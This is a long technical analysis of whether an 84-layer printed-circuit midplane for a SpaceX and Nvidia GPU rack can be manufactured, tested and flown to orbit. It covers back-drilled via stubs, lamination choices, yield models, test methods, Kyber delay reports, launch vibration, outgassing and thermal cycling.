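Degerstrom and colleagues say that manufacturers often quote a leftover stub of 10 to 15 mils (0.25 to 0.38 millimetres), partly because they don't know the exact depth of each layer. In the assumed midplane, that safety margin is the height of three or four layers. If the whole board came out of the press 5% thinner than planned, a drill set to a fixed depth would be off by 0.4 millimetres at the far layers. A factory can drill more accurately by measuring each board, for example by detecting when the bit touches a chosen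 inner layer.

We can estimate how much of a 53-gigahertz signal a stub reflects. If the stub has the same impedance as the track and a 0.8-millimetre stub blocks the signal completely, the share of the voltage reflected is:

t ÷ √(4 + t²), where t = tan(90° × stub length ÷ 0.8 mm)

| Leftover stub | Voltage reflected |
|---|---|
| 0.13 mm | 13% |
| 0.25 mm | 26% |
| 0.38 mm | 42% |
| 0.80 mm | 100% |

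Even the shortest commonly quoted stub, 0.25 millimetres, therefore narrowly fails the older −12 dB rule for reflections, and the longest fails it by a wide margin. Reflections do more damage on a two-way link, so Kessel's maker would probably have to keep stubs close to 0.13 millimetres, little more than the distance between two layers, at both ends of every track.

Each board would also need up to 20,736 back-drilled holes, or fewer if some tracks run on layers where the leftover stub is already short. KGI's 2025 report treated more than 6,000 per board as a sharp increase. DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器用PCB規格升級 帶動高階背鑽機需求爆發* (2026) reports surging demand for high-end back-drilling machines as vias become more important to signal quality.

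### Surface finish

Finally, the factory etches the outer layers and coats the exposed copper to prevent tarnishing, usually with a very thin layer of tin, silver, or nickel and gold. On a backplane, workers normally push the connectors in without solder, and each springy pin stays in place by pressing against the wall of its hole. A loose hole makes poor contact, while too much copper or tin makes the hole tight and can cause the pin to buckle or crush the plating.

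The same steps are harder on the thick board because liquid gets trapped in deep holes, especially back-drilled ones, whose rough ends have no protective plating. Chemicals left there can corrode the copper months later. The pins also limit back-drilling, since each pin needs a certain length of plated wall to grip. A track on a layer very close to its own connector would therefore keep a stub the factory can't remove.

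### Pressing once, or joining thinner boards

OKI presses all 124 layers at once, a process its staff described as conventional. Between 60 and 70% of its first boards were good. The alternative is to make two or more thinner boards, called sub-stacks, and join them. Altium's *Sequential Lamination vs. Sub-Lamination PCB Stackup Builds* explains that the manufacturer presses, drills and plates each sub-stack separately, then bonds them together with prepreg.

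Prepreg is an insulator, so the bond carries no signals. Manufacturers usually connect the sub-stacks by drilling and plating more holes through the full board after the last pressing. They can instead fill small openings in the bonding sheet with metal paste, which fuses to copper pads on both sides in the press. Paste avoids the deep holes, but thousands of hidden joints have to line up and survive heating and cooling.

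If SpaceX's supplier splits the midplane into two 42-layer halves, each will be 4 millimetres thick, and holes confined to one half will have an aspect ratio of 16. The factory can then remove those holes' stubs and test each half before joining the two. But the compute trays plug into one face and the switch trays into the other, so every signal has to cross between the halves. If plated holes make the crossing, each signal wire has one shallow hole and one that goes through the whole board. That would halve the number of full-depth signal holes to 10,368, still with an aspect ratio of 32. Removing the deep holes altogether would require paste joints or something like them.

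The halves also go through the press a second time, so their layers move again. If one half shrinks 0.01% more than the other, their corners end up 0.046 millimetres apart. Each round of plating also thickens the copper, and the board may warp if the extra copper is lopsided. In an example from Altium's *PCB Sub-Laminations With Mechanically-Drilled Vias*, some layers are plated once and another three times.

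Sub-stacks can avoid some back-drilling, because a hole that ends at the inner face of a sub-stack leaves no stub for a track on that face. Degerstrom and colleagues built their 26-layer board from a 12-layer and a 14-layer sub-stack partly for this reason. They also used laser-drilled holes, and got four layers fit for their fastest signals. Kessel's board would need at least 13 such layers by the layout estimate, and perhaps around 40, so most of its holes would still need back-drilling.

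Pressing the board once is simpler if SpaceX can accept the signal loss from narrow tracks in an 8-millimetre board. OKI's board is a precedent for the number of layers, though not for the signal speed. If SpaceX needs wider tracks and a 12-millimetre board, pressing once would leave holes 48 times as deep as they are wide. Joining two 6-millimetre halves with paste would reduce that ratio to 24.

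## Estimating yield and testing the board

Yield is the share of boards that pass every test. The simplest argument that Kessel's board will have a low yield is that one bad layer ruins the whole board. If each layer has the same chance p of being good, and the board has n layers, then:

yield = pⁿ

| Chance that each layer is good | 20 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 43% | 21% |
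| 99.5% | 90% | 66% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 86% |

The same arithmetic applies to other stacks. 快科技's *HBM堆到20层良率崩了！理论良率仅36%* (2026) gives a theoretical yield of 36% for memory made of 20 stacked chips, which matches the formula if each layer succeeds 95% of the time.

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% more than doubles the estimated yield of an 84-layer board, but nobody has published p for a board like Kessel's.

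### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Factories inspect inner sheets before pressing them, so most bad layers never get into a board. Suppose each face of the assumed midplane's 41 cores has a 1% chance of a fatal fault, and inspection catches 95% of the bad cores. About 2% of cores start out bad, but only about 0.1% of those that pass inspection are bad. The chance that all 41 cores are good is then 96%, compared with 44% without inspection. The factory throws away less than one core per board.

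The formula also assumes that faults in different layers are unrelated. But in the 12-layer backplane described in I-Connect007's *Material Matters*, stress in the laminate was the main cause of failure. Choosing sheets more carefully raised the yield from about 70% to at least 97% without changing the number of layers, so a prediction based on layer count alone would not have accounted for the main cause. Under the formula, going from 12 layers to 84 means taking the yield to the seventh power, which turns 70% into 8% and 97% into 81%.

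Faults with a shared cause also tend to collect on the same boards. Ten fatal faults can ruin ten boards if they are spread out, but only one if they all land together. Chip makers allow for this with another formula:

yield = (1 + F ÷ a)⁻ᵃ

F is the average number of fatal faults per board, and a smaller a means the faults are more strongly clustered. For 84 layers with a 99% yield each, F is 0.84. If a is 1, the board yield is 54%, compared with 43% without clustering.

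Finally, many faults don't belong to any one layer. PCBX's *Key Difficulties and Tips for Backplane PCB Fabrication*, a guide from a board vendor, lists alignment, drilling, plating, connections to inner layers and stubs as the main difficulties. Most of these concern holes, and the assumed midplane has 41,472 of them. If one hole in a million is bad, 96% of boards have no bad holes. At one in 100,000 the share is 66%, and at one in 10,000 it is less than 2%. A board with half as many layers but the same connectors would need as many holes, although shallower ones that are easier to plate.

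### A model that counts holes and pressing

A better estimate separates pressing from the faults that occur in individual cores and holes:

yield = P × e⁻ᶠ

P is the chance that the board comes out of the press well bonded and aligned. The exponent F is now the average number of fatal faults from cores, plated holes and back-drilled holes. The rates below are assumptions chosen to show a plausible range. They apply to 41 cores, 41,472 plated holes and 20,736 back-drilled holes.

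| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing and alignment succeed | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Bad cores that escape inspection | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bad plated holes per million | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Bad back-drilled holes per million | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Average fatal faults, F | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| **Yield** | **87%** | **65%** | **23%** |

In the middle case, getting rid of every bad core would raise the yield only from 65% to 68%. Perfect pressing alone would raise it to 76%, and perfect holes alone would raise it to 82%. Reducing the number of layers therefore helps mainly by making the board easier to align and its holes easier to drill and plate.

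Replacing failed boards also takes time. *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产*, a 26 November 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, cites figures from the Global Electronics Association, an industry body. In September, orders for circuit boards were 56% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were only 13% higher. Delivery of some boards with many layers now takes 16 to 20 weeks or longer, and the association doesn't expect clear relief until mid-2028.

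With waits that long, SpaceX would have to order extra boards in advance. If it needed ten good boards and the yield was 65%, ordering 15 would give it only a 56% chance of getting them. It would have to order 20 to be about 95% sure. If faults affected whole batches, even 20 might not be enough.

### The trouble with Nvidia's Kyber midplane

The closest precedent for Kessel's board is the midplane in Nvidia's Kyber rack. Nvidia showed the first prototype in March 2025. According to Lockwood, it had four compute chassis, each with its own midplane. A year later Huang presented a revised version, which heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) describes as having three levels: a board with the CPUs and GPUs, a midplane and a backplane. By then the design had two midplanes per rack.

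In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. The Next Web quoted the firm as writing that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, gives the most detailed account of the firm's six posts, but it contains no yield figure and does not identify the manufacturing step that causes the trouble.

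Shares in the laminate maker Kingboard Laminates fell 18% after the report, and those of the board maker Ibiden fell by as much as 10%, according to Quartz. Kingboard's shares had already risen by more than 470% that year, so they were vulnerable to any bad news.

Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. In *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, Li (2026) treated this as a denial of the delay, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia might have meant a roadmap it had already revised. Nvidia gave no further details when the site asked. In late November, 钛媒体 still attributed the delay to SemiAnalysis and noted that Nvidia had not confirmed it.

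In its brief reply, Nvidia did not address whether the midplane is hard to make. The report's claim that it is seems easy to believe, because the holes are deep and the board is large. The 2028 date is less certain because SemiAnalysis is its only source.

### 78, 104 or 156 layers

Tom's Hardware and 龙 both describe Kyber's midplane as a 78-layer board made by joining three 26-layer sections. They appear to draw on the same trade analyses, and some of the figures are doubtful. 龙 gives the width and spacing of the tracks as 25 micrometres or less. A track that narrow would lose well over 100 dB per metre by the earlier formula for copper loss, so the figure can't describe the long NVLink tracks. The analyses also say that a cabled design would need more than 20,000 cables. Kyber's 144 GPUs need 10,368 pairs, so this figure probably counts single wires.

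The 104-layer figure is probably for another board. I-Connect007 gives it for "the midplane and CX9/CPX boards". The CX9 and CPX boards sit inside a compute tray, so this midplane is probably the small one in the same tray. The article also gives Rubin's switch board 24 layers, while Chu and colleagues give it 32. Layer counts may have changed during development, or some published counts may be wrong.

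The simplest explanation for SemiAnalysis's figure of 156 is still that it is the total for Kyber's two midplanes. But 78, 104 and 156 are all multiples of 26, so they could also be the counts for boards built from three, four and six sections of the same kind. In that case, 156 could be the count for a single very thick board in an abandoned design.

Tom's Hardware puts the 78-layer board at close to a square metre. Two boards of that size would not fit in an ordinary rack, whose face is 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres tall, or about 1.3 square metres. The figure may cover both boards together, or it may come from a version with only one.

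The best-supported count for Kyber is 78 layers per board, because it appears in the most recent coverage and fits the two-midplane design. 财联社 writes that having nearly half as many layers could greatly improve Kessel's yield, but if each Kyber board has 78 layers, the model gives the two designs about the same yield.

The argument works better if 156 was the layer count for one board serving 144 GPUs. That board would have 77 cores and twice as many holes as Kessel's. If pressing it is as risky as pressing two of Kessel's boards and needing both to succeed, the middle case gives a yield of 42%, compared with 65% for Kessel. The real gap would probably be wider, because the holes would also be deeper.

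Building a board from sections can save material because the factory can test the sections and join only the good ones. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 46% of 78-layer boards pressed in one go would be good, compared with 77% of 26-layer sections. Joining three of these sections uses less material per good board as long as the joining step works more than 59% of the time. For Kessel's board in two 42-layer halves, joining would have to work more than 66% of the time.

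### Boards with more than 80 layers

Manufacturers have for years built boards with more layers than Kessel's 84. The industry's limit had long been 108 layers before OKI introduced a 124-layer board for testing chips, according to *OKI Reaches New Heights With a 124-Layer PCB* (James, 2025). 钛媒体 reports that Victory Giant, a Chinese supplier of AI server boards, says it can make boards with more than 100 layers.

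OKI's early yield of 60 to 70% gives a rough check on the model. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to 71 to 79% for an 84-layer board of the same size, but Kessel's board is probably larger. OKI doesn't appear to have published its board's area, so this comparison assumes a disc 440 millimetres across. Kessel's midplane, assumed to be 450 by 800 millimetres, would have 2.4 times that area. If the number of faults rises with area as well as layers, the estimate drops to between 44 and 56%, between the model's middle and unfavourable cases.

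There is no public price or sales volume for OKI's board either. A chip maker needs only enough boards for its test machines and can pay a lot for each one, while SpaceX would need one for every rack. According to IT之家, SemiAnalysis now puts SpaceX's 2027 target at about 13 gigawatts of computing capacity. At 220 kilowatts per rack, each gigawatt would take about 4,500 racks, not counting power for cooling. With a yield of 65%, the factory would have to start about 7,000 boards per gigawatt.

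Ordinary backplanes are closer in size to Kessel's board but have fewer layers. LCSC says they usually have 8 to 64 layers and measure up to 600 by 800 millimetres. Kessel's board could fit within that area, but its 84 layers are 20 more than the top of the range. Existing boards therefore make it plausible that a factory could build a few working samples, but they are little evidence that one could build thousands that carry NVLink signals over half a metre.

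Factory capacity is another obstacle. Victory Giant says its orders for the most complex boards extend into 2028, and that its main customers' demand for 2027 already slightly exceeds its capacity. For boards with more than 70 layers, the company is exploring copper-paste joints, which 钛媒体 lists among its experimental processes.

### What each test can find

The first test of a finished board is electrical continuity. A machine puts probes on both ends of each conductor to check that current flows, then applies a voltage between conductors that should be separate. This finds broken tracks, short circuits and wrong connections, but it can miss a hole with too little copper on its wall.

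The longest assumed track, 0.56 metres long and 0.14 millimetres wide, has a resistance of about 4.6 ohms if its copper is 0.015 millimetres thick. A healthy hole through the whole board has a resistance of about 0.008 ohms. If the copper along one millimetre of the hole is a fifth of its proper thickness, the resistance rises by 0.004 ohms, less than 0.1% of the total. A track 1% narrower than planned would add more than ten times as much, so the test can't pick out the bad hole.

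Measuring each hole separately works much better, because the same fault raises the hole's resistance by half. The probes need copper at both ends of the hole, and back-drilling removes it from one, so the factory would have to take this measurement before back-drilling.

#### Signal measurements

A board can pass the continuity test and still be unable to carry NVLink signals. Technicians can check a pair with time-domain reflectometry, which sends a sharp voltage step along the pair and records the echoes. A signal moves about 0.17 millimetres per picosecond in this board, so a fault 100 millimetres from the probe returns an echo after about 1,200 picoseconds. The method locates long stubs and tracks of the wrong width. Short stubs are harder to see, because a signal travels to the end of a 0.25-millimetre stub and back in only about 3 picoseconds, which is less than the rise time of many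 factory instruments.

A network analyser gives more complete results because it measures loss and reflection at each frequency, including 53 gigahertz, which matters most here. But at two minutes per pair, measuring all 5,184 pairs on one board would take 173 hours, or just over a week.

Factories usually measure a sample instead, often on coupons, small test pieces made at the edge of the same panel. Sampling is good at detecting the wrong laminate or a general error in track width, but it is likely to miss a few bad pairs. If 10 of the 5,184 pairs are bad, a random sample of 50 has only a 9% chance of including at least one of them.

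These instruments also test pairs while most neighbouring pairs carry no signal, unlike in a working rack. The most realistic test is to plug in real trays, run NVLink at full load and count the errors. This can reveal crosstalk and echoes that earlier tests missed, but SpaceX could do it only after paying for the board, connectors and assembly.

#### Cutting, X-rays and heat

To look inside a hole, technicians cut through it, polish the cut and examine it under a microscope. The cross-section shows how thick the copper is, whether the layers line up, and any cracks or leftover resin. Cutting destroys the sample, so factories normally cut coupons instead of the board. A few coupon holes can show that the plating bath worked properly, but not that all 41,472 holes in the board are good. Testing coupons can also miss poor alignment, which in the 12-layer backplane usually affected just one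 corner.

X-rays can inspect the board without damaging it. They show copper clearly, so they can reveal a hole that has missed its pad or passed too close to a ground layer. In an 84-layer board, however, the copper of more than 40 ground layers overlaps in the image. A CT scan combines images from many angles to separate the layers, but it works best on small objects, and X-rays passing through Kessel's board edge-on would have to cross at least 450 millimetres of it. X-rays can also miss hairline cracks and thin films of resin between a hole's wall and an inner layer.

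Heat exposes some of these weak joints. Laminate might expand through its thickness by 50 parts per million for each degree Celsius, compared with 17 for copper. If the board warms by 100 degrees, 8 millimetres of laminate expands by 0.026 millimetres more than the copper wall of a hole would on its own. This stretches the copper by about 0.3%, enough to deform it permanently, and most of the stretching happens where the wall is thinnest.

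In a heat-cycling test, technicians heat and cool a sample hundreds of times, for example between −40 and 125 °C, and commonly count a 10% rise in resistance as a failure. The test uses up much of the sample's life, so factories run it on coupons or on boards they won't ship. It therefore can't find an individual weak hole in a board that ships. A few milder cycles followed by another continuity test would catch some of the worst holes without wearing out the rest. Boards for orbit would also need vibration and vacuum tests.

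### What a factory can repair

| Fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Bad core, found before pressing | Replace the core |
| Stub too long | Drill the hole again, slightly deeper |
| Thin copper in a hole | Plate again, but only before back-drilling and surface finishing |
| Damaged connector | Press out the connector and fit a new one, if the holes are still sound |
| Break or short circuit inside the finished board | Usually none for a fast signal |

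On slower boards, technicians can bridge a broken track with a wire on the surface, but an ordinary wire would reflect too much of a 53-gigahertz signal. A short shielded cable might work, but it would need space between the connectors and a good joint at each end.

Spare pairs could save some boards that can't be repaired. In the Kyber prototype, Patel and colleagues found that each GPU has a connector with positions for 80 pairs and uses 72. The connectors on the switch side have 152 positions and use 144. Nobody has reported that Nvidia uses the eight unused positions on either connector to replace bad pairs, and the chips would also need a way to redirect signals to them.

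SpaceX could instead accept boards with one bad pair and switch off the affected link. The GPU at one end would lose 3 to 6% of its NVLink bandwidth, depending on whether it has 36 links or 18. If each bad hole disabled only one pair, accepting boards with one bad hole would raise yield from 65% to 80% in the middle case, and from 23% to 42% in the unfavourable one.

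## Judging the board for launch and orbit

Kyber Galaxy, the space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 announced on 1 December 2026, is the strongest official evidence that a rack like Kessel could go to orbit. NVIDIA designed it with SpaceX, and Elon Musk linked it to Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data-centre satellites in low Earth orbit. No such system has flown yet.

Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who presented the rack, told the audience that it weighs about 0.5 tonnes and that engineers had made it about three times smaller and lighter than the racks on the ground, TechSpot reported. Nvidia aims to launch it in 2027. In an August post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk gave the fourth quarter of 2027 for the first launch and 2028 for "significant scale".

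US regulators approved up to a million of Musk's Starmind satellites in November, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Tangermann (2026) writes in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* that each would be roughly the size of the International Space Station.

### Is Kyber Galaxy Kessel?

Nvidia describes Kyber Galaxy as "cableless", but it uses the same word for the ground rack's compute tray. Andrew Bell, Nvidia's head of hardware engineering, told Fast Company Middle East that the tray "actually has two cables". GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's technical description, provides better evidence. It reports that a midplane links 18 compute blades to nine switch blades and sits where the Oberon rack has its cable spine. SemiAnalysis had reported the same arrangement for Kessel three weeks earlier.

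No published account appears to identify Kyber Galaxy as Kessel, or to give the layer count or laminate of Kyber Galaxy's midplane. The two projects also differ in who supplies what. According to IT之家, SpaceX would buy bare chip packages for Kessel instead of Nvidia's "L6" boards, which come with the chips already mounted. For Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia provides the computing system, and its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. Nvidia also plans a smaller version with the performance of a four-GPU system, and wants other space companies to build on the design. Kessel is reportedly for SpaceX alone, on the ground as well as in orbit.

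These are mostly differences in business arrangements, which don't rule out a shared board. In his August post, Musk said SpaceX designed the space NVL72 "in partnership with Nvidia". It would be strange for SpaceX to develop two different midplanes at once for the same satellites, each joining 18 compute trays to nine switch trays. The board that SemiAnalysis described is therefore probably Kyber Galaxy's midplane or a close variant. But this is an inference, and Nvidia did not confirm the 84 layers in its announcement.

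### How much weight the board saves

If 0.5 tonnes is a third of the ground rack's weight, that rack weighs about 1.5 tonnes and Kyber Galaxy is about a tonne lighter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) compares it with a Kyber rack, but Buck was talking about racks already in use, which do not include Kyber. GeekRadar treats the one-third figures as targets and applies them only to the computing package.

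The cable spine can account for very little of that one-tonne saving. Its only published weight, which is doubtful, is a little over 30 kilograms, so removing it and putting nothing in its place would account for about 3% of the saving. Even a 100-kilogram spine would account for only 10%.

SpaceX would also have to put something in its place. The estimate below is for the midplane assumed earlier, which measures 450 by 800 by 8 millimetres. It assumes 44 nearly solid copper layers and 40 signal layers with copper over a quarter of their area. It also assumes that the copper in every layer is 0.015 millimetres thick and that the insulation has a density of 1.9 grams per cubic centimetre. The weights of the connectors and the frame are guesses.

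| Part | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Copper in the board | 2.6 kg |
| Resin and glass or quartz | 4.9 kg |
| 144 connectors at 70 g each | 10 kg |
| Aluminium frame and crossbars | 5 kg |
| **Total** | **22.5 kg** |

On these figures, the board saves about 8 kilograms compared with a 30-kilogram spine, less than 1% of the tonne. A 12-millimetre board would weigh almost 3 kilograms more. The amount of copper hardly changes, since 3.2 kilometres of cable with two 0.25-millimetre wires contains about 2.8 kilograms of it. Plastic, connectors and supports make up most of the weight of both the board and the spine.

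Other parts offer much larger savings. Nvidia reworked the thermal, mechanical and electrical components, according to EconoTimes. The ground rack's frame has more than 45 kilograms of extra steel to withstand the force of plugging in the trays. Since nobody will pull out a tray in orbit, technicians could press the trays into place with a factory jig and bolt them down, and the rack could launch without the extra steel.

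The copper busbars that carry power through a rack can weigh more than the whole cable spine. NVIDIA says its planned 800-volt supply would make 200 kilograms of busbars unnecessary in future high-power racks, though the NVL72's own busbar is probably lighter. SpaceX may also count some equipment, such as pumps and power converters, as part of the spacecraft. The half-tonne figure would then leave out that equipment, but the rocket would still have to carry it.

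Nvidia could also come close to its volume target, a third of the ground rack's volume, by packing the existing trays tightly and leaving out most of the rest. If the ground rack is 2.2 metres tall, 0.6 wide and 1.1 deep, it fills about 1.45 cubic metres, and a third of that is 0.48. The 27 trays alone, at 44.5 millimetres high and an assumed 0.45 metres wide and 0.8 deep, fill about 0.43. The 132 millimetres of extra depth behind the trays amounts to about 0.1 cubic metres over their combined height, a tenth of the volume saved.

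The board's main advantage for launch and orbit is its shape. Putting the switch trays behind the compute trays makes the stack 18 trays high instead of 27, or 0.8 metres instead of 1.2. Cables could also connect trays placed back to back, but thousands of them would need room to bend between the two sets of connectors. A board needs only 8 to 12 millimetres, plus room for the connectors.

### Shaking the board on a rocket

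During launch, the engines push a payload steadily as the rocket accelerates, while noise and engine vibration shake it at many frequencies at once. In its Falcon 9 user guide, SpaceX tells designers of heavier payloads to allow for up to 6 g along the rocket and 2 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. For satellites that share a flight, SpaceX gives a random vibration of about 5.1 g, a root-mean-square average over all frequencies. Musk expects Starship to carry the Starmind satellites, so these figures are a stand-in.

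NASA's general test standard, GSFC-STD-7000, calls for shaking a component weighing up to 22.7 kilograms at 14.1 g to qualify its design. The level is lower for heavier components because rockets cannot shake them as hard. For a half-tonne package, the standard's formula gives between 5 and 6 g, close to SpaceX's figure.

The danger for a large flat board is resonance. Like a drumhead, it has a natural frequency at which small pushes build up into a large movement. Engineers estimate the result with Miles' equation:

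average acceleration in g = √(π/2 × f × Q × W)

Here f is the natural frequency in hertz, Q is how strongly the board amplifies a vibration at that frequency, and W is the strength of the shaking near it, in g² per hertz. The peaks are commonly taken as three times the average. The midplane and its connectors weigh about 17.5 kilograms. With the stiffness assumed earlier and a Q of 10, the board would bow by these amounts if the acceleration were at right angles to its face:

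| | Resting on supports at both sides | Clamped at both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 33 Hz | 74 Hz |
| Bow under a steady 6 g | 1.8 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Peak bow, Falcon 9 vibration | 1.0 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Peak bow, NASA test for a half-tonne package | 1.9 mm | 0.7 mm |

None of this would break the laminate, because a bow of 2 millimetres stretches the board's surface by only about 0.04%. The connectors are more vulnerable, because a board on loose supports would use up or exceed the 1.5 millimetres of play that Amphenol allows.

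Shaking during launch could wear out the connectors. A short interruption in the signal would not matter, since SpaceX could leave NVLink switched off until the satellite reaches orbit. But if the board bows while the trays stay still, every pin near the middle slides back and forth in its contact. At 33 hertz, one minute of strong shaking would do this about 2,000 times, and makers typically rate a backplane connector for only a few hundred insertions. Most of these movements would be much shorter than an insertion, but even movements of a few hundredths of a millimetre can wear through thin gold plating, a process engineers call fretting.

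The remedy is to make the trays and the board move together. SpaceX could bolt crossbars to the board between the rows of connectors and lock every tray to the same frame. The locks matter as much as the crossbars, because without them a 15-kilogram tray would push on its connectors with almost 900 newtons at 6 g. Mounting the board parallel to the rocket's axis would also help, because the 6 g load would then act in the board's stiff direction and only the 2 g sideways load would bow it.

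Cables avoid part of this problem because a cable's connector can move with the tray it is plugged into. But a cable can wear through its insulation if it rubs against its neighbour or a metal edge, and a wire tends to break where it leaves the flexible cable and enters a rigid connector. Bending can also wrinkle the foil shield around a pair of wires. The pair would still conduct, but the wrinkle would reflect part of a 53-gigahertz signal.

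Spacecraft builders have long experience with these faults. NASA has a workmanship standard for cables and harnesses, NASA-STD-8739.4. Builders tie cables down at short intervals and pad them wherever they cross an edge. Nvidia's cables sit in cartridges that technicians fasten with 54 screws, so they can move less than a loose harness.

The board therefore has no clear advantage over cables at launch. It eliminates thousands of parts that can chafe, but it needs a stiffer structure to protect the same 20,736 signal contacts at the trays. Neither an 84-layer midplane nor a spine of five thousand fast cables appears to have flown, so either would need vibration testing.

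### What comes out of the materials in a vacuum

Plastics, resins and glues contain small amounts of water, solvent and unreacted chemicals. In a vacuum these escape as vapour, a process called outgassing, and some of the vapour condenses on colder surfaces. On a Starmind satellite, this residue could darken the solar cells, make the radiators less effective or cloud the lenses of any laser links.

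The usual outgassing test, ASTM E595, heats a sample to 125 °C in a vacuum for 24 hours, with a collecting plate nearby at 25 °C. NASA generally allows the sample to lose up to 1% of its mass in total, and up to 0.1% of its mass to condense on the plate. The European standard, ECSS-Q-ST-70-02, uses the same percentages but excludes from the lost mass any water the sample later reabsorbs, since water rarely stays on a surface at room temperature.

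If the 4.9 kilograms of insulation in the midplane only just passed the test, it would release up to 49 grams of vapour, of which 4.9 grams could condense. That is enough to coat one square metre with a film 5 micrometres thick, or 100 square metres with a film 0.05 micrometres thick. Real conditions should be milder than the test because the board would be well below 125 °C.

Insulation is the easier part of a cable to approve. Fast cables often use fluoropolymers such as PTFE and FEP, which generally pass by a wide margin in NASA's published test results. Soft PVC does badly because the oils that keep it flexible evaporate. Nvidia has not named the plastics in its spine, and the jackets, glues, tapes and labels would also need checking.

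Boards made with polyimide and epoxy resins have a long record in space, and makers of some low-loss microwave laminates publish passing outgassing results. No such result for M10 appears to be public. There is some reason for optimism, though. Water strongly absorbs fast signals, so laminate makers choose resins for these grades that take up little water.

The board also exposes much less surface than the cables. Its two faces total 0.72 square metres, while 3.2 kilometres of cable 5 millimetres in circumference has a surface of 16 square metres. Solid copper layers inside the board block vapour, which escapes slowly through the edges and the walls of the drilled holes. This slow escape is a drawback before launch, because the factory has to bake the board for a long time to dry it. Chemicals trapped in deep back-drilled holes would be harder to remove, and in orbit they could spread to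 other parts.

Boards for space and boards for the ground also differ in surface finish. Space programmes generally forbid pure tin, a common coating for boards with push-in connectors, because it can grow fine metal whiskers that cause short circuits. A supplier making boards for both uses would have to finish them all in silver or gold, or run two finishing processes.

TechSpot reports that Nvidia chose low-outgassing materials for Kyber Galaxy, which suggests that the companies don't plan to seal the whole package in gas. The midplane's materials will presumably have to be low-outgassing too. Outgassing is therefore a reason to choose materials carefully for either design, but only a weak reason to prefer a board.

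### Heat and the copper in the holes

By the earlier estimate, warming an 8-millimetre board by 100 degrees makes its resin expand 26 micrometres more than the copper walls of its holes. The risk in orbit depends on how large and how frequent the temperature changes are. Copper springs back from stretches of up to roughly 0.1 to 0.2%. Larger stretches deform it permanently, and repeating them eventually cracks it.

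| Temperature change | Example | Mismatch | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | Sunlight to shadow, with coolant flowing | 4 µm | 0.05% |
| 70 °C | Restart at 50 °C after cooling to −20 °C | 18 µm | 0.23% |
| 100 °C | The earlier estimate | 26 µm | 0.33% |
| 155 °C | −55 to +100 °C | 41 µm | 0.51% |

European engineers have traditionally used the last range, over 500 cycles, to qualify soldered space electronics. The orbital examples are assumptions, since neither company has published temperatures for Kyber Galaxy. The estimated stretch is slightly too high on average, because the copper pulls back on the resin, but too low wherever the copper wall is thin.

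A thicker board has a larger mismatch, but its holes are also longer, so the average stretch is the same. Thickness matters indirectly, because the plating is thin in the middle of deep holes and the copper stretches more there. If it stretches three times as much as the average, a 15-degree change stretches it by 0.15%, which is close to the limit.

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day, or more than 27,000 times in five years. If each pass through the Earth's shadow changed the board's temperature by 100 degrees, even good holes could fail. But Kyber Galaxy has liquid cooling, and the board produces almost no heat, since all the NVLink signals entering it carry only about 10 watts. Its temperature would follow that of the coolant and the trays. SpaceX could keep temperature changes small by controlling the coolant flow, or by choosing an orbit along the line between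 day and night, where satellites are in sunlight most of the time.

The worst temperature swings would come from shutdowns. With the GPUs off and the radiators still facing cold space, the coolant loop could cool quickly unless heaters kept it warm. That might happen only tens of times in a satellite's life.

A midplane with push-in connectors and no soldered parts also avoids the strain of the soldering oven. Ordinary boards go through this oven at around 240 °C, where resin can expand several times as much per degree as it does at normal temperatures.

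Cables have no plated holes, but the boards inside the trays do, so a cabled rack would still have part of the problem. Cables also tolerate expansion across the rack better. Aluminium might expand by 23 parts per million per degree, and the board by 16 along its height. Over 800 millimetres and 70 degrees, an aluminium frame would grow 0.4 millimetres more than the board, pushing the connectors at the top and bottom about 0.2 millimetres out of line with their trays, whereas a cable would bend. A frame made of a material that expands like the board would avoid most of this misalignment.

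The cooling system must also remove the rack's heat, which is harder than protecting the board. *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (James, 2026) reports a payload power of 120 kilowatts, with peaks of 150, for SpaceX's first computing satellite. Voltgrid News reports that the ground NVL72 draws between 156 and 227 kilowatts, depending on its setting. The GPUs may therefore have to run more slowly in orbit than on the ground. The board would not change this, because it doesn't produce power or make the radiators or the launch cheaper.

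### When nobody can replace it

On the ground, cables can be replaced one cartridge at a time, but nobody will visit a Starmind satellite to do that, so after launch a failed cable is as permanent as a failed track on the board. The comparison between cables and board then depends on how much of the rack each fault disables.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| One pair | One GPU loses 3 to 6% of its NVLink bandwidth |
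| One GPU's connector | That GPU can no longer use NVLink |
| One switch tray | Every GPU loses about 11% of its bandwidth |
| Damage across the whole interconnect | The GPUs can no longer work as one machine |

The smaller faults have the same effects with cables or a board, provided the software can shut down a bad link and carry on. An operator could also run a model on 64 of the GPUs and keep eight in reserve. NASA describes this kind of redundancy as common in traditional spacecraft, which can keep working after one element fails. Small satellites have more centralised electronics, so one failure can stop everything.

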